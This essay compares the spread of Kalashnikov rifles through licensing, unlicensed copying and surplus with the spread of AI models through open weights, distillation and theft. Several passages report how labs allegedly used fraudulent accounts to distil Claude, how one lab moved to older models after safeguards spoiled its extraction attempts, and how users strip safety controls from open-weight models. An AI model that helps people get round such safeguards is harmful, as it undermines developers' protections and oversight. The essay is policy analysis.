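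Some of the best evidence for this comes from soldiers who could choose their weapons. Hastings reports that special forces in many countries, who usually had that choice, carried Kalashnikovs for at least two decades. Israel's Sayeret Matkal unit preferred them to both the M16 and the Israeli Galil. A US Marine sergeant in Vietnam, asked by a colonel why he carried one, answered, "Because it works." No Soviet patron had supplied these men, and they could easily have got other rifles.

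But most people who used a Kalashnikov had no such choice. When the radio programme *Fresh Air* asked Chivers why child soldiers favour it, he said that "the weapon that's out there is the weapon that tends to get used" (WRVO, *The AK-47*, 2010). He also credited the design, saying that the rifle was almost intuitive to handle and survived neglect, though he called it "in some ways" a mediocre weapon because it was inaccurate at long range. The Small Arms Survey says that simplicity may explain much of the rifle's popularity, but that other assault rifles are almost as simple and never became nearly as popular.

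A determined supplier can give even a difficult technology to selected governments. The Soviet Union did so with shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, which are much harder to make than the rifle. According to the Small Arms Survey, it licensed nine countries to produce them, including Bulgaria, Egypt, North Korea and Vietnam, although most states could not have developed such a missile themselves. Far more states could keep producing the rifle without constant help.

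Ease of use mattered most after the weapons left government hands. Early machine guns were expensive and heavy, and needed several men and often draught animals, so for decades almost nobody but governments had them. A teenager could carry a Kalashnikov and a few hundred rounds. When rifles got out of the storehouses of Uganda's dictator, Idi Amin, they armed warlords, criminals and the rebel leader Joseph Kony, who used child soldiers. Soviet policy explains why there were so many rifles and which governments and movements received them first, but the rifles' portability and simplicity explain much better why those recipients could not keep them from everybody else.

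### The argument applied to AI

The equivalent argument about AI is that only a few companies can afford to build the best models, so everyone else's access depends on what those companies publish, sell or keep to themselves.

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes model release as a gradient rather than a choice between open and closed. A developer can use a model only internally, offer it to chosen customers, sell access to the public, or publish the weights with or without conditions. The terms determine what the recipient can do, as they did with Soviet licences.

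Suppliers can withhold a capability even from people who could afford it. In June 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at agentic work, meaning tasks with many steps, and cost about half as much to run. Users could also download it and remove its safety controls, which they could not do with Claude or ChatGPT. For a hacker who wants an unrestricted model, this difference matters much more than the running cost.

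Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggests how publishing a model's weights can widen access to it. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model on 17 July 2026, because it did not have enough computing capacity to meet demand. It planned to release the weights by 27 July so that other organisations could host K3, and it published them before the end of the month. While Moonshot was the only host, new customers had to wait, whatever they were willing to pay. Publishing the weights let them use any other host with enough chips, although it did not make the model cheaper to run.

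Path dependence may also have a counterpart in AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that wide adoption of China's open models leads to improvements, which attract more users. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, and developers had made over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. By comparison, the Small Arms Survey counted just over 160 derivatives of the Kalashnikov after half a century.

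However, switching models seems much easier than switching rifles. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were already moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before K3 appeared, and describes OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. A company that has heavily adapted Qwen may have good reason to stay with it, but a company that only sends requests through a marketplace has little reason to stay with any model. If users can switch this easily, releasing weights early won't keep them for decades, and price will matter more to them than it did to a Soviet client.

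The weakest part of the argument is its claim that there are only a few suppliers. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* describes American developers spending vast sums on each new model while competitors, some of which give their models away, quickly catch up. In the early 1950s Moscow could withhold the Kalashnikov from China because nobody else made it. A single AI company has less control if several others can soon publish something similar. The supplier explanation is therefore more plausible for the handful of leading developers as a group than for any one of them.

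### Where the comparison with rifles fails

The spread of the rifle illustrates how a supplier loses control. Bulgaria and other Warsaw Pact members once needed Soviet consent to export rifles made under licence, but they kept supplying arms for wars after the alliance ended. Similarly, a developer cannot recall model weights after publishing them, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* points out that others can alter the models to bypass their safeguards.

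The main difference is that model weights are easy to copy. Somebody had to build every Kalashnikov, so the rifle's spread depended on decades of decisions to build, subsidise and run factories. A developer has to decide only once to publish a model's weights. The initial release therefore matters more for a model than for a rifle. Copying a model in quantity also needs no planned economy, so Chivers's argument from overproduction, which explains the 100 million rifles well, has no real equivalent for models.

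The number of copies also isn't comparable between rifles and AI models. Each rifle can arm only one person at a time, while one copy of a model running on enough chips can serve thousands of users. A million downloads might also include many that nobody ever runs.

Publishing a model's weights also gives a developer much less choice over who benefits. Moscow could arm one side in a war and refuse the other. A company can decide whether to release its weights, but once they are on a public site, its customers, its competitors and any criminals who want them can all download them. A closed service is closer to Soviet patronage in this respect, because the developer can accept one customer and reject another.

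A business that depends on a closed AI service can lose the capability if the developer ends its access, much as a client that relied on Soviet resupply could run short of arms in a war. But someone who has downloaded a model's weights and has enough chips can keep using that version without the publisher's help, and needs the publisher only for a better one.

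## Copying with and without permission

According to the Small Arms Survey, Russian factories had about 10 to 12 per cent of the world market in Kalashnikov rifles in the mid-2000s. Some of the other producers had a valid Russian licence, some had an expired Soviet one, and some had never sought one. If the producers without permission did as well as those with it, the owner's licensing decisions mattered little, and the rifle spread because it was cheap to copy. AI developers face a similar problem, because a rival can train its own model on a closed model's outputs without the developer's consent.

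### Counting the copyists

In a 2007 study, the Survey tried to count both licensed and unlicensed producers. It looked for every weapon or type of ammunition that one country was making to another's design in August 2006, and found 212 cases. It classed a case as licensed only if a source explicitly mentioned a licence, and as unlicensed only if a source explicitly indicated that there was none.

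| | All cases | Military rifles and carbines | Soviet or Russian designs, all types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed | 121 (57%) | 35 (64%) | 22 (27%) |
| Unlicensed | 51 (24%) | 14 (25%) | 33 (40%) |
| Unclear | 40 (19%) | 6 (11%) | 27 (33%) |
| Total | 212 | 55 | 82 |

The 57 per cent is a share of cases, so a plant making 500 rifles a year counts for as much as one making 50,000. The study's list of main findings wrongly presents it as a share of the weapons these producers make.

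The Survey's estimate that 60 to 80 per cent of new military rifles come from producers who got the technology from others is also rough. Data on output under licence are scarce, so the Survey took the known volumes for ten licensee states, assumed that a production cycle lasts 15 to 20 years, and calculated an average of 9,600 to 10,500 weapons a year per agreement. Multiplying this by the 55 rifle cases gives 530,000 to 580,000 rifles a year, out of a world total that earlier editions put at 700,000 to 900,000 military small arms. The method assumes that a Chinese factory makes as many rifles as a Nigerian one, and that unlicensed producers make as many as licensed ones. On the same assumptions, the 14 clearly unlicensed cases would account for about 140,000 rifles a year.

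Many unlicensed producers had permission when they started. Bulgaria got its Kalashnikov licence from the Soviet Union, and its factory went on making the rifle after the licence expired around 1999. Poland and Romania also make weapons with technology they got from Moscow decades ago. The Russian government claims that most Soviet licences have lapsed, and Soviet and Russian designs make up 33 of the 51 unlicensed cases. The share of producers who learned to make a weapon without any help from the design's owner is therefore probably well below 24 per cent.

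Some producers copied weapons without help, usually by reverse engineering, which means taking a weapon apart and analysing its design to build another. China makes an unlicensed copy of the American M16, and Iran makes an unlicensed copy of the Chinese version. China has also licensed Bangladesh to make a Kalashnikov-type rifle and Pakistan to make a Soviet heavy machine gun, both of which China had itself copied without a licence.

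### What a licence transfers

A licence to make a rifle can transfer drawings, machine tools and even a complete plant, along with knowledge that is harder to write down. The licensor's engineers may talk to the licensee's, train its workers or let them watch a production line. The licensee keeps what it has learned, so the Survey concludes that withdrawing a licence, for example after the licensee has gone to war, would not usually make much difference.

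Conditions on exports are nearly as hard to enforce. Between 1991 and 1995, Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, signed three decrees authorising exports of arms and ammunition made under licence. The paperwork listed Panama and Venezuela as destinations, but the weapons reached Ecuador, which was then fighting Peru on their border. In 2003 Bulgaria's state arms company won an American contract to supply the new Iraqi army with 40,000 Kalashnikovs at about $65 each. Russia believed such exports violated the old Soviet agreements. When it opened talks with the former licensees, they generally agreed to pay royalties but would not let Moscow decide where they could sell.

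Russia's legal position was also weak, because nobody patented the Kalashnikov until 1997. Izhmash, the Russian manufacturer, therefore cannot claim intellectual property rights over the early designs. It has since obtained patents in 14 countries, but these cover only its later modifications.

### Whether rifle makers needed permission

Rifle technology is mature and therefore "in principle, accessible", yet licensing still "greatly facilitates the multiplication of sources". This is the most important finding for choosing between the two explanations. Many countries could have worked out how to make rifles themselves, but far more made them, and sooner, because an owner of the technology helped. Of the 52 countries that had acquired small-arms technology, 27 produced only under licence.

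Some of those 27 countries might have had an arms industry even without a willing licensor, since they may have bought a licence only because it cost less than designing a weapon. Mexico's experience suggests that such a country could produce its own weapon instead. In 2005 the Mexican government announced that it would make Heckler & Koch's G36 rifle under licence, with a government investment of $45 million and a $27 million purchase of German machinery. It then calculated that it could develop and produce its own rifle for $4.4 million, and chose to do that. Its rifle, the FX05, looks almost exactly like a G36. Mexico says that it is a different weapon. Heckler & Koch confirmed that there was no licence and began investigating whether Mexico had copied parts of the firing mechanism.

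Mexico had learned much about making rifles with Heckler & Koch's consent before it went ahead without it. It was one of the 15 countries that the company had licensed to make its earlier G3, and it had experimentally assembled another of the company's rifles from German parts. Mexico's decision is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that cost matters more than permission. Permission apparently mattered most for a country's first rifle and much less for later ones.

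### What an open-weight release transfers

Weights alone are not enough to run a model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight release as one that includes the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into the pieces the model processes), a full description of the architecture (the network's layout), and enough code to run the model on any input.

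Stanford HAI notes that few releases include the training data and training code. Without them, the recipient can't repeat the training from scratch and gets little help in training a better model.

An open-weight release makes copying easier than a rifle licence does, but it teaches the recipient less. A licensee has to learn how to make rifles, and the skills it gains are useful for the next design. Someone who downloads a model can make any number of copies without learning how to train one.

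Developers often publish some of their methods separately, as DeepSeek did for V3, and other developers learn from them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists replicating other laboratories' innovations as one way for a laboratory with little compute to keep up. It also points out that many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models, came from companies with a lot of compute, such as OpenAI and Google. If a developer publishes its weights but not its methods, competitors can use and adapt the model but must still work out for themselves how to make the next one.

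The legal terms have become looser. Alibaba limited the smallest and largest versions of Qwen 2.5, released in 2024, to research, and DeepSeek initially restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3. In 2025 both companies released more capable models, Qwen3 and R1, under standard licences that allow almost any use, modification or redistribution. Stanford HAI thinks the success of such models has put pressure on other developers to release theirs. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

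### From Llama to Qwen

Some recipients of open-weight models have become suppliers. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese developers hurried to produce their own language models. Many built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They used both the model and its architecture, which developers can also use to train new weights from scratch.

Chinese developers did not depend on Llama for long. DeepSeek released R1 little more than two years after ChatGPT appeared. In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. That month, 63 per cent of the new adapted models published there were based on Chinese models.

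Meta's release of Llama resembles the Soviet Union's decision in the 1950s to give China the Kalashnikov design, which created another supplier. But China's version, the Type 56, was still essentially a Soviet rifle, whereas Chinese AI developers were soon training their own models with their own improvements to the architecture. Alibaba, at least, could have afforded to do this without Llama. Keeping Llama closed would probably have delayed the leading Chinese companies by months and smaller developers by longer, but this is a guess, because Chinese developers could also have learned from other published research.

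American developers now learn from Chinese models too. According to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an article by the American investment firm Sequoia Capital, the US company Thinking Machines did the first stage of training for its Inkling model independently. It then used text generated by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, to begin teaching Inkling how to respond to users. Thinking Machines used a Chinese model because Moonshot's terms allowed this, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's would have prohibited the same use of their models' outputs.

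### Learning from a closed model's answers

Distillation, the training of one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher"), is the closest equivalent in AI to unlicensed production. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the term to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, where it had the narrower meaning of training the student to match the probabilities that the teacher assigned to possible outputs. Today the student usually just learns to predict the teacher's text.

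Developers routinely distil models with permission. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its best image generator into smaller versions that it released with open weights. OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models.

The dispute is about companies that use a closed model to train a competitor. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all regarded this as a breach of their terms of service. Like Moscow before the Kalashnikov patents, the three companies base their claim on an agreement that is hard to enforce against a foreign company.

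Distillation reveals less than reverse engineering a rifle. Someone who takes a rifle apart can measure every component, but a distiller never sees the teacher's weights and can only train another model to behave similarly. The student's quality depends partly on how many outputs the distiller can collect and how much compute it has for training, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body. A country can copy a rifle from a single captured specimen, while a distiller needs a steady supply of answers. If the developer stops selling access, the distiller can use only the answers it already has.

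### What the American companies allege

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) with Claude models. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. Anthropic says it attributed all these campaigns with high confidence.

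| Company accused | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Z.ai | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
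| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | not accused | no figure |

OpenAI has made similar claims. It told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation, according to Just Security. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of widespread distillation.

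The numbers in the table come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and has long lobbied for tighter controls on chip sales to China. They measure traffic, not what the student models learned, and Anthropic says some of the traffic had other uses. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, saving at least some of them for training. Anthropic also says Z.ai used most of one batch of more than three million exchanges to clean up training data it had already collected.

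Still, it is hard to argue that no distillation took place. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* found Chinese research that explicitly describes distilling Western models. It is harder to tell how much distillation contributed to the models that Chinese companies released.

### How the accused replied

The accused companies have said little. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly by publication. In June, when Anthropic first accused Alibaba, eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* gave a much lower figure than the one Anthropic published in September. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, reported that Alibaba did not answer a request for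 comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. They quoted Tian Feng, who called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian formerly worked at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list of accused companies three months later.

The sharpest argument was about Moonshot's Kimi K3, which appeared in mid-July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, claimed that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China rejected the accusation and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Some researchers pointed to a lack of evidence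 and to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied with a joke, in a post quoted in Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Xia wrote that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness world record by creating a frontier model in 15 days. Anthropic had in fact announced Fable 5 on 9 June, which would have given Moonshot more than five weeks, still very little time to collect answers, train a model of 2.8 trillion weights on them and release it.

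Anthropic's September account also fits poorly with Kratsios's claim. In it, Anthropic says that the campaigns it identified targeted its Opus models, and that the vast majority of the customer requests Moonshot passed on went to Opus. Moonshot may well have learned from Claude, but the public evidence that K3 learned from Fable is weak.

### Amodei and the industry letter

In a statement on Anthropic's website in late July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch, so China can build much better models than its supply of chips would otherwise allow. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers "to within a few months of the US frontier", but not level with it. If he is right, Chinese developers have come this close partly because American companies sell access to their models, and they would fall further behind if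 they could no longer collect those models' answers.

Amodei was responding partly to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July also signed by Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The letter defends distillation as a widely used way to improve and test models, and part of a long tradition of learning from existing technologies. It asks policymakers not to confuse distillation with misappropriation.

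However, the letter calls unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models a legitimate concern and recommends targeted legal and commercial measures against them. Amodei said he agreed. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, another Washington think tank, interpreted the letter as rejecting the charge that Moonshot had built Kimi on stolen material, but the letter never mentions Kimi or Moonshot. OpenAI, one of the signatories, accused Moonshot of distillation two months later. The two sides agree that distillation is legitimate with permission, and disagree mainly about how much harm it does without it.

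### How much distillation contributes

*The Distillation Game* (2026) provides some direct evidence from a small experiment. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on worked solutions from three commercial models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They compared the results with those from training on questions and final answers alone.

| Training | GSM8K (easier maths problems) | MATH (harder maths problems) |
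|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Worked solutions from commercial models | 51.8–54.8% | 12.1–16.3% |

The worked solutions helped a lot with the easier problems but added only one to five percentage points on the harder ones. Some of the gain in a model that starts below one per cent may also come from learning how to set out an answer. The experiment shows that a student model can learn a great deal from a closed model's outputs, but that it may gain little on difficult tasks. It is weaker evidence about companies like Moonshot, whose models are hundreds of times larger and go through much more training.

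In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert, an independent researcher who trains open models, writes that developers use distillation mainly at an early stage, when a stronger model's answers give their own model examples of how to reason. The data sets for this stage contain on the order of a million prompts. Developers then go through a long process of generating and filtering more data, followed by extensive reinforcement learning. Lambert argues that distillation contributes a smaller share of the final performance as developers expand these later stages. He also thinks that, given the timing, Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3.

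Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Researchers who publish their full training methods have struggled to get better results by switching to stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller model works best. If Lambert is right, denying Chinese developers the latest American model might do little harm to their training, since an older model or an open one could work just as well.

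His figure of a million prompts is far smaller than the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. The two are not directly comparable, because one complex task can involve many exchanges and developers discard much of what they collect. Still, the difference is a reason not to use the volume of traffic to measure how much a model learned.

Beren (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*. Beren accepts that outputs from frontier models are an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but argues that they are far from the main cause of Chinese progress and that losing them would not greatly slow Chinese labs.

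Anthropic disagrees, saying that in its own research, distillation significantly improved models' coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. This evidence is relevant because Anthropic can run the experiment on Claude itself, but its September report gives no scores to show how large the improvement was.

Microsoft AI (2026) says that it trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch without distilling anyone else's model. The model scored 97 per cent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 52.8 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. If so, a developer can build a strong model without distillation. But Microsoft has far more chips than most Chinese developers, so its success doesn't test the argument that distillation matters because it makes up for a lack of compute.

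Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that if distillation became impossible, the laboratories that rely on it would suffer a temporary setback. Independent companies would suffer most, while large technology companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have valuable data of their own. This seems more plausible than the view that Chinese models are essentially copies or the view that distillation makes no difference. Distillation probably saves developers time and money, and saves poor developers more than rich ones, but it doesn't replace the rest of the work of building a model.

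### Whether a supplier can stop it

Distillers depend on what the leading companies choose to sell. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Withholding a model from the public seems to prevent distillation, but the company loses most of the customers who would have paid for it.

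Safeguards on one model may only send distillers to other models. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model because they thought the safeguards on those were weaker. If this account is correct, the safeguards protected Fable but did not stop Z.ai from getting similar material elsewhere.

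A rifle maker has a similar problem when it refuses a licence, because the customer can turn to another manufacturer or copy a rival's weapon. Once a country has learned to make rifles, it can go on making them indefinitely, and the rifles stay useful for decades. But distillers have to return to the leading models repeatedly to keep up with the frontier, so the leading companies, if they act together, can still limit what distillers learn long after the first copying.

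### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets the model itself rather than an imitation. The thief needs neither the developer's permission nor the compute to train a student model, and can alter the model and remove its safeguards as with an open-weight release. The campaigns that Anthropic describes collected answers, not weights. But the industry letter warns that closed models "can be breached", and theft is possible even when a developer sells access to no one. Theft therefore matters most for the models that developers withhold because they consider them too dangerous. A thief would still need enough chips to run the stolen model, and would have to break in again to get its successor.

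## Surplus rifles and superseded AI models

Private buyers of Kalashnikovs mostly get used ones. When Phillip Killicoat, an Oxford economist, collected prices from around the world for the Small Arms Survey, 92 per cent of the rifles were second-hand. Some were very cheap. A Kalashnikov cost $12 in Angola in the early 1990s and $15 in Mozambique a few years later, although a Chinese factory needed about $40 to make a copy. Prices could fall below the cost of production only because somebody else had already paid for the rifles.

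The buyer in Mozambique could afford a rifle because governments and armed groups had already brought so many into the region that prices were low.

### How rifles become surplus

An army that adopts a new rifle or cuts its troop numbers is left with weapons it has to guard, sell, give away or destroy. In *Significant Surpluses*, Gobinet considers sales, donations and recycling as ways to dispose of Albania's official surplus. Rifles also leave state stockpiles through what Killicoat calls "spillovers", when a government supplies rebels in a rival neighbouring country, and "leakages", when corrupt soldiers sell weapons or rebels seize them.

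The price can then move quickly, as it did in Iraq. According to the Small Arms Survey, a Kalashnikov there cost $80 to $150 before the invasion of 2003. Would-be arms dealers took and hoarded rifles from caches around the country that were meant for citizens to use against the invading forces. After the Iraqi army's defeat, the price fell to between $50 and $80. By 2006 it was $400 to $800, because Iraqis wanted rifles for security, crime and fighting, while foreign troops kept neighbouring countries from fully meeting the demand. Manufacturing costs can hardly explain such swings within three years.

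### Albania in 1997

Albania is the best-documented case of a state losing its weapons stocks. Several pyramid investment schemes collapsed there, wiping out about $1.5 billion in private savings. Humanitarian Practice Network's *Albania (May 1997)* (1997) describes how the mass protests that followed turned into looting of military and police depots.

Global Initiative's *Unburying guns from Albania's past* reports that looters took 549,775 weapons, more than 839 million pieces of ammunition and 16 million explosives, in a country of roughly three million people. That is about 1,500 rounds per weapon, so the looters also had enough ammunition to use the guns. The weapons count is uncertain, since Brown's *The Munitions Challenge in Albania* gives a figure of over 600,000.

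Most of the stock had come from China and Russia during the Communist period. If those two suppliers had refused, the depots would probably have held far fewer weapons. The looters would have paid nothing even if rifles had cost twice as much to make, so production cost explains very little about how these Albanians came to be armed. But China and Russia had decided decades earlier to arm a government, not the looters, who got the weapons in 1997 because that government's authority collapsed.

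The guns also lasted. By 2005 the authorities had reportedly collected nearly 223,000 of them, or 41 per cent, along with about 14 per cent of the ammunition. About 327,000 guns were still missing. Albanians had handed in only 1,863 small arms and light weapons by March 2017, during an amnesty that year. According to Global Initiative, most of the guns in the private arsenals it describes came from the looting of 1997.

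### What Killicoat measured

Killicoat's data set has 326 prices that buyers outside government paid or were quoted in 115 countries, grouped into four five-year periods between 1986 and 2005. More than half come from a Norwegian archive of documents on the illicit arms trade, and most of the rest from field research, American officials and a journalist who had followed the trade for 15 years. The average price was $156 in Africa, $303 in the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, and $927 in Western Europe.

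To explain the differences, Killicoat used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes when the others are held constant:

P = β₀ + β₁I + β₂M + β₃R + β₄S + e

P is the price in a given country and period. I is income, M is the motivation to buy a rifle, R is the cost that regulation adds, and S covers other costs of supply. The β terms are the effects to be estimated, and e is the part of the price that the model does not explain. Most of these factors cannot be observed directly, so Killicoat used substitutes, such as distance from Moscow for the cost of transport.

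The table gives the main results from the version that also tests for an effect of the Soviet collapse. That version uses 228 prices from 81 countries.

| Factor | Estimated effect on price | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness (per point on a World Bank index) | +$173 | $61 |
| Neighbours' military spending (per percentage point of GDP) | −$28 | $11 |
| Location in Africa | −$302 | $121 |
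| Distance from Moscow (natural logarithm) | +$125 | $62 |
| The period 1991–95 | −$41 | $30 |

The standard error measures how much an estimate might vary by chance. By convention, researchers call an effect significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. The directions of the effects are more informative than their sizes. Killicoat warns against taking the sizes literally, and this version accounts for only 17 per cent of the variation in prices.

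Rifles were more expensive where governments worked better, presumably because such governments enforce their gun laws. They were cheaper where neighbouring countries spent more on their armed forces, which Killicoat attributes to spillovers and leakages. One state's purchases thus seem to lower the price for rebels and criminals in neighbouring countries. A country's own military spending had no clear effect.

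The finding about porous borders is much weaker. There were no data on how porous borders were, so Killicoat used whether a country was in Africa as a proxy. African countries have 3.4 neighbours on average, compared with 2.1 elsewhere. Any other distinctive feature of Africa that the model left out would produce the same discount. The study's text puts the discount at about $200, but its regression tables give $293 to $394. Its published data also list six African countries, including Egypt, Ethiopia and Ghana, under Asia. The Small Arms Survey (2013), which called this the most significant quantitative study to date, still listed porous borders among the study's findings.

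Killicoat also found that cheaper rifles were associated with a higher risk of civil war. A 10 per cent rise in the average world price would lower the risk by about 0.5 per cent. The result held under several statistical methods meant to separate the effect of prices on war from the effect of war on prices. Prices tended to rise when a war started and fall once it ended, and leftover weapons kept them low in the surrounding region for some time. So a government that arms one faction can make rifles cheaper for a later rebellion, possibly in another country. But the effect on the risk of war is small, and rebels need many things besides cheap rifles.

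### Whether the Soviet collapse made rifles cheaper

The end of the Soviet Union may not have made Kalashnikovs much cheaper. Many people believe it flooded the world with cheap ones, as in the film *Lord of War*, whose hero sells off Ukraine's arsenal. A 2012 paper in *Global Policy* also holds that Cold War surplus lowered prices, but the $41 fall that Killicoat estimated for 1991–95 was not statistically significant. Killicoat's explanation is that a resale market already existed, because the superpowers' clients had been selling on their weapons throughout the Cold War to buyers of any political allegiance.

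The prices do not suggest a general crash. Of the 44 countries for which Killicoat had prices in both 1986–90 and 1991–95, the price rose in 18, fell in 14 and stayed the same in 12. The average for all countries with data fell from $402 to $393 between those periods, then rose to $538 in the late 1990s.

However, a statistically insignificant estimate does not rule out an effect. With a standard error of $30, the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about $100, roughly a fifth of the average price, to a rise of about $18. Killicoat is more careful in *Weaponomics*, a version of the study for the World Bank, and says only that the collapse "does not have as large an impact" as people generally believe.

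The comparison has a more serious flaw than its margin of error. It compares 1991–95 with all the other years, and two of the three other periods came later. If surplus rifles had kept prices down until 2005, prices would have been lower in those later periods too, and the estimate would leave out much of the effect. Killicoat acknowledges that only 45 prices date from before the collapse. The regression also holds government effectiveness constant. If the collapse made rifles cheaper by leaving weak governments that could not guard their depots, that fall in price would be counted as an effect of weak government rather than of the collapse.

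Albania is a discouraging check on the data. The price there was $300 in 1986–90, $50 in 1991–95 and $150 in 1996–2000, so it apparently tripled in the period when looters emptied the depots of half a million weapons. Perhaps the later price dates from before the looting, or a source gave the wrong year for the earlier one. With only one price for each five-year period, the data can fail to show the effect of even so large a loss.

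Killicoat's result and the usual view could both be right. Surplus may have lowered prices sharply where it arrived and much less elsewhere, while strong demand raised them in some places. Between the late 1980s and the early 1990s, the price fell from $500 to $200 in Uganda but rose from $120 to $200 in Pakistan. Even where prices did not fall, they might have been higher without the surplus. Rifles were also cheaper closer to Moscow over the whole period, which suggests that Soviet supply mattered both before and after 1991. There is fairly good evidence that surplus makes rifles cheap but poor evidence that the Soviet collapse was a turning point, though the evidence is too thin to rule that out.

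### When a developer publishes an old model

The closest equivalent to a surplus rifle in AI is a model that its developer has replaced. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, has had the clearest policy on releasing such models. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source*, Musk planned to publish each Grok model after completing the next one. The company has not followed this plan closely.

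| Model | First available | Weights published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | March 2024 | 4 months |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | August 2025 | 12 months |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | not by late 2026 | over 21 months |

xAI actually published Grok-1 twelve days before it announced the successor, Grok-1.5. Grok 2 came out six months after Grok 3 had replaced it, when Grok 4 was already available. Dey (2025), in *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5*, reported Musk's promise to publish Grok 3 about six months later. (Musk called the published model Grok 2.5, while the files are labelled Grok 2.) When the time came, Musk answered "Yes" to a question about whether Grok 3 would be released, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, drawing on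 a Reddit discussion, said that a year after the promise the model was still unpublished.

The terms also became stricter. xAI published Grok-1 under a standard licence that allows almost any use. The Grok 2 licence permits free use for research and other non-commercial purposes, but The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* notes that the licence forbids using the model to develop or train other large AI models. Like the Soviet restrictions on exports of licensed rifles, this ban is meant to stop recipients from becoming suppliers.

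An army that replaces its rifles is under some pressure to get rid of the old ones, since it has to store and guard them. A developer is under much less pressure, because an old model's files cost almost nothing to keep. OpenAI had not published GPT-4 by early 2025, two years after its launch. A developer that does publish an old model must have other reasons. TechRadar suggests goodwill, free improvements by outside developers, and new customers for the latest version, which stays exclusive.

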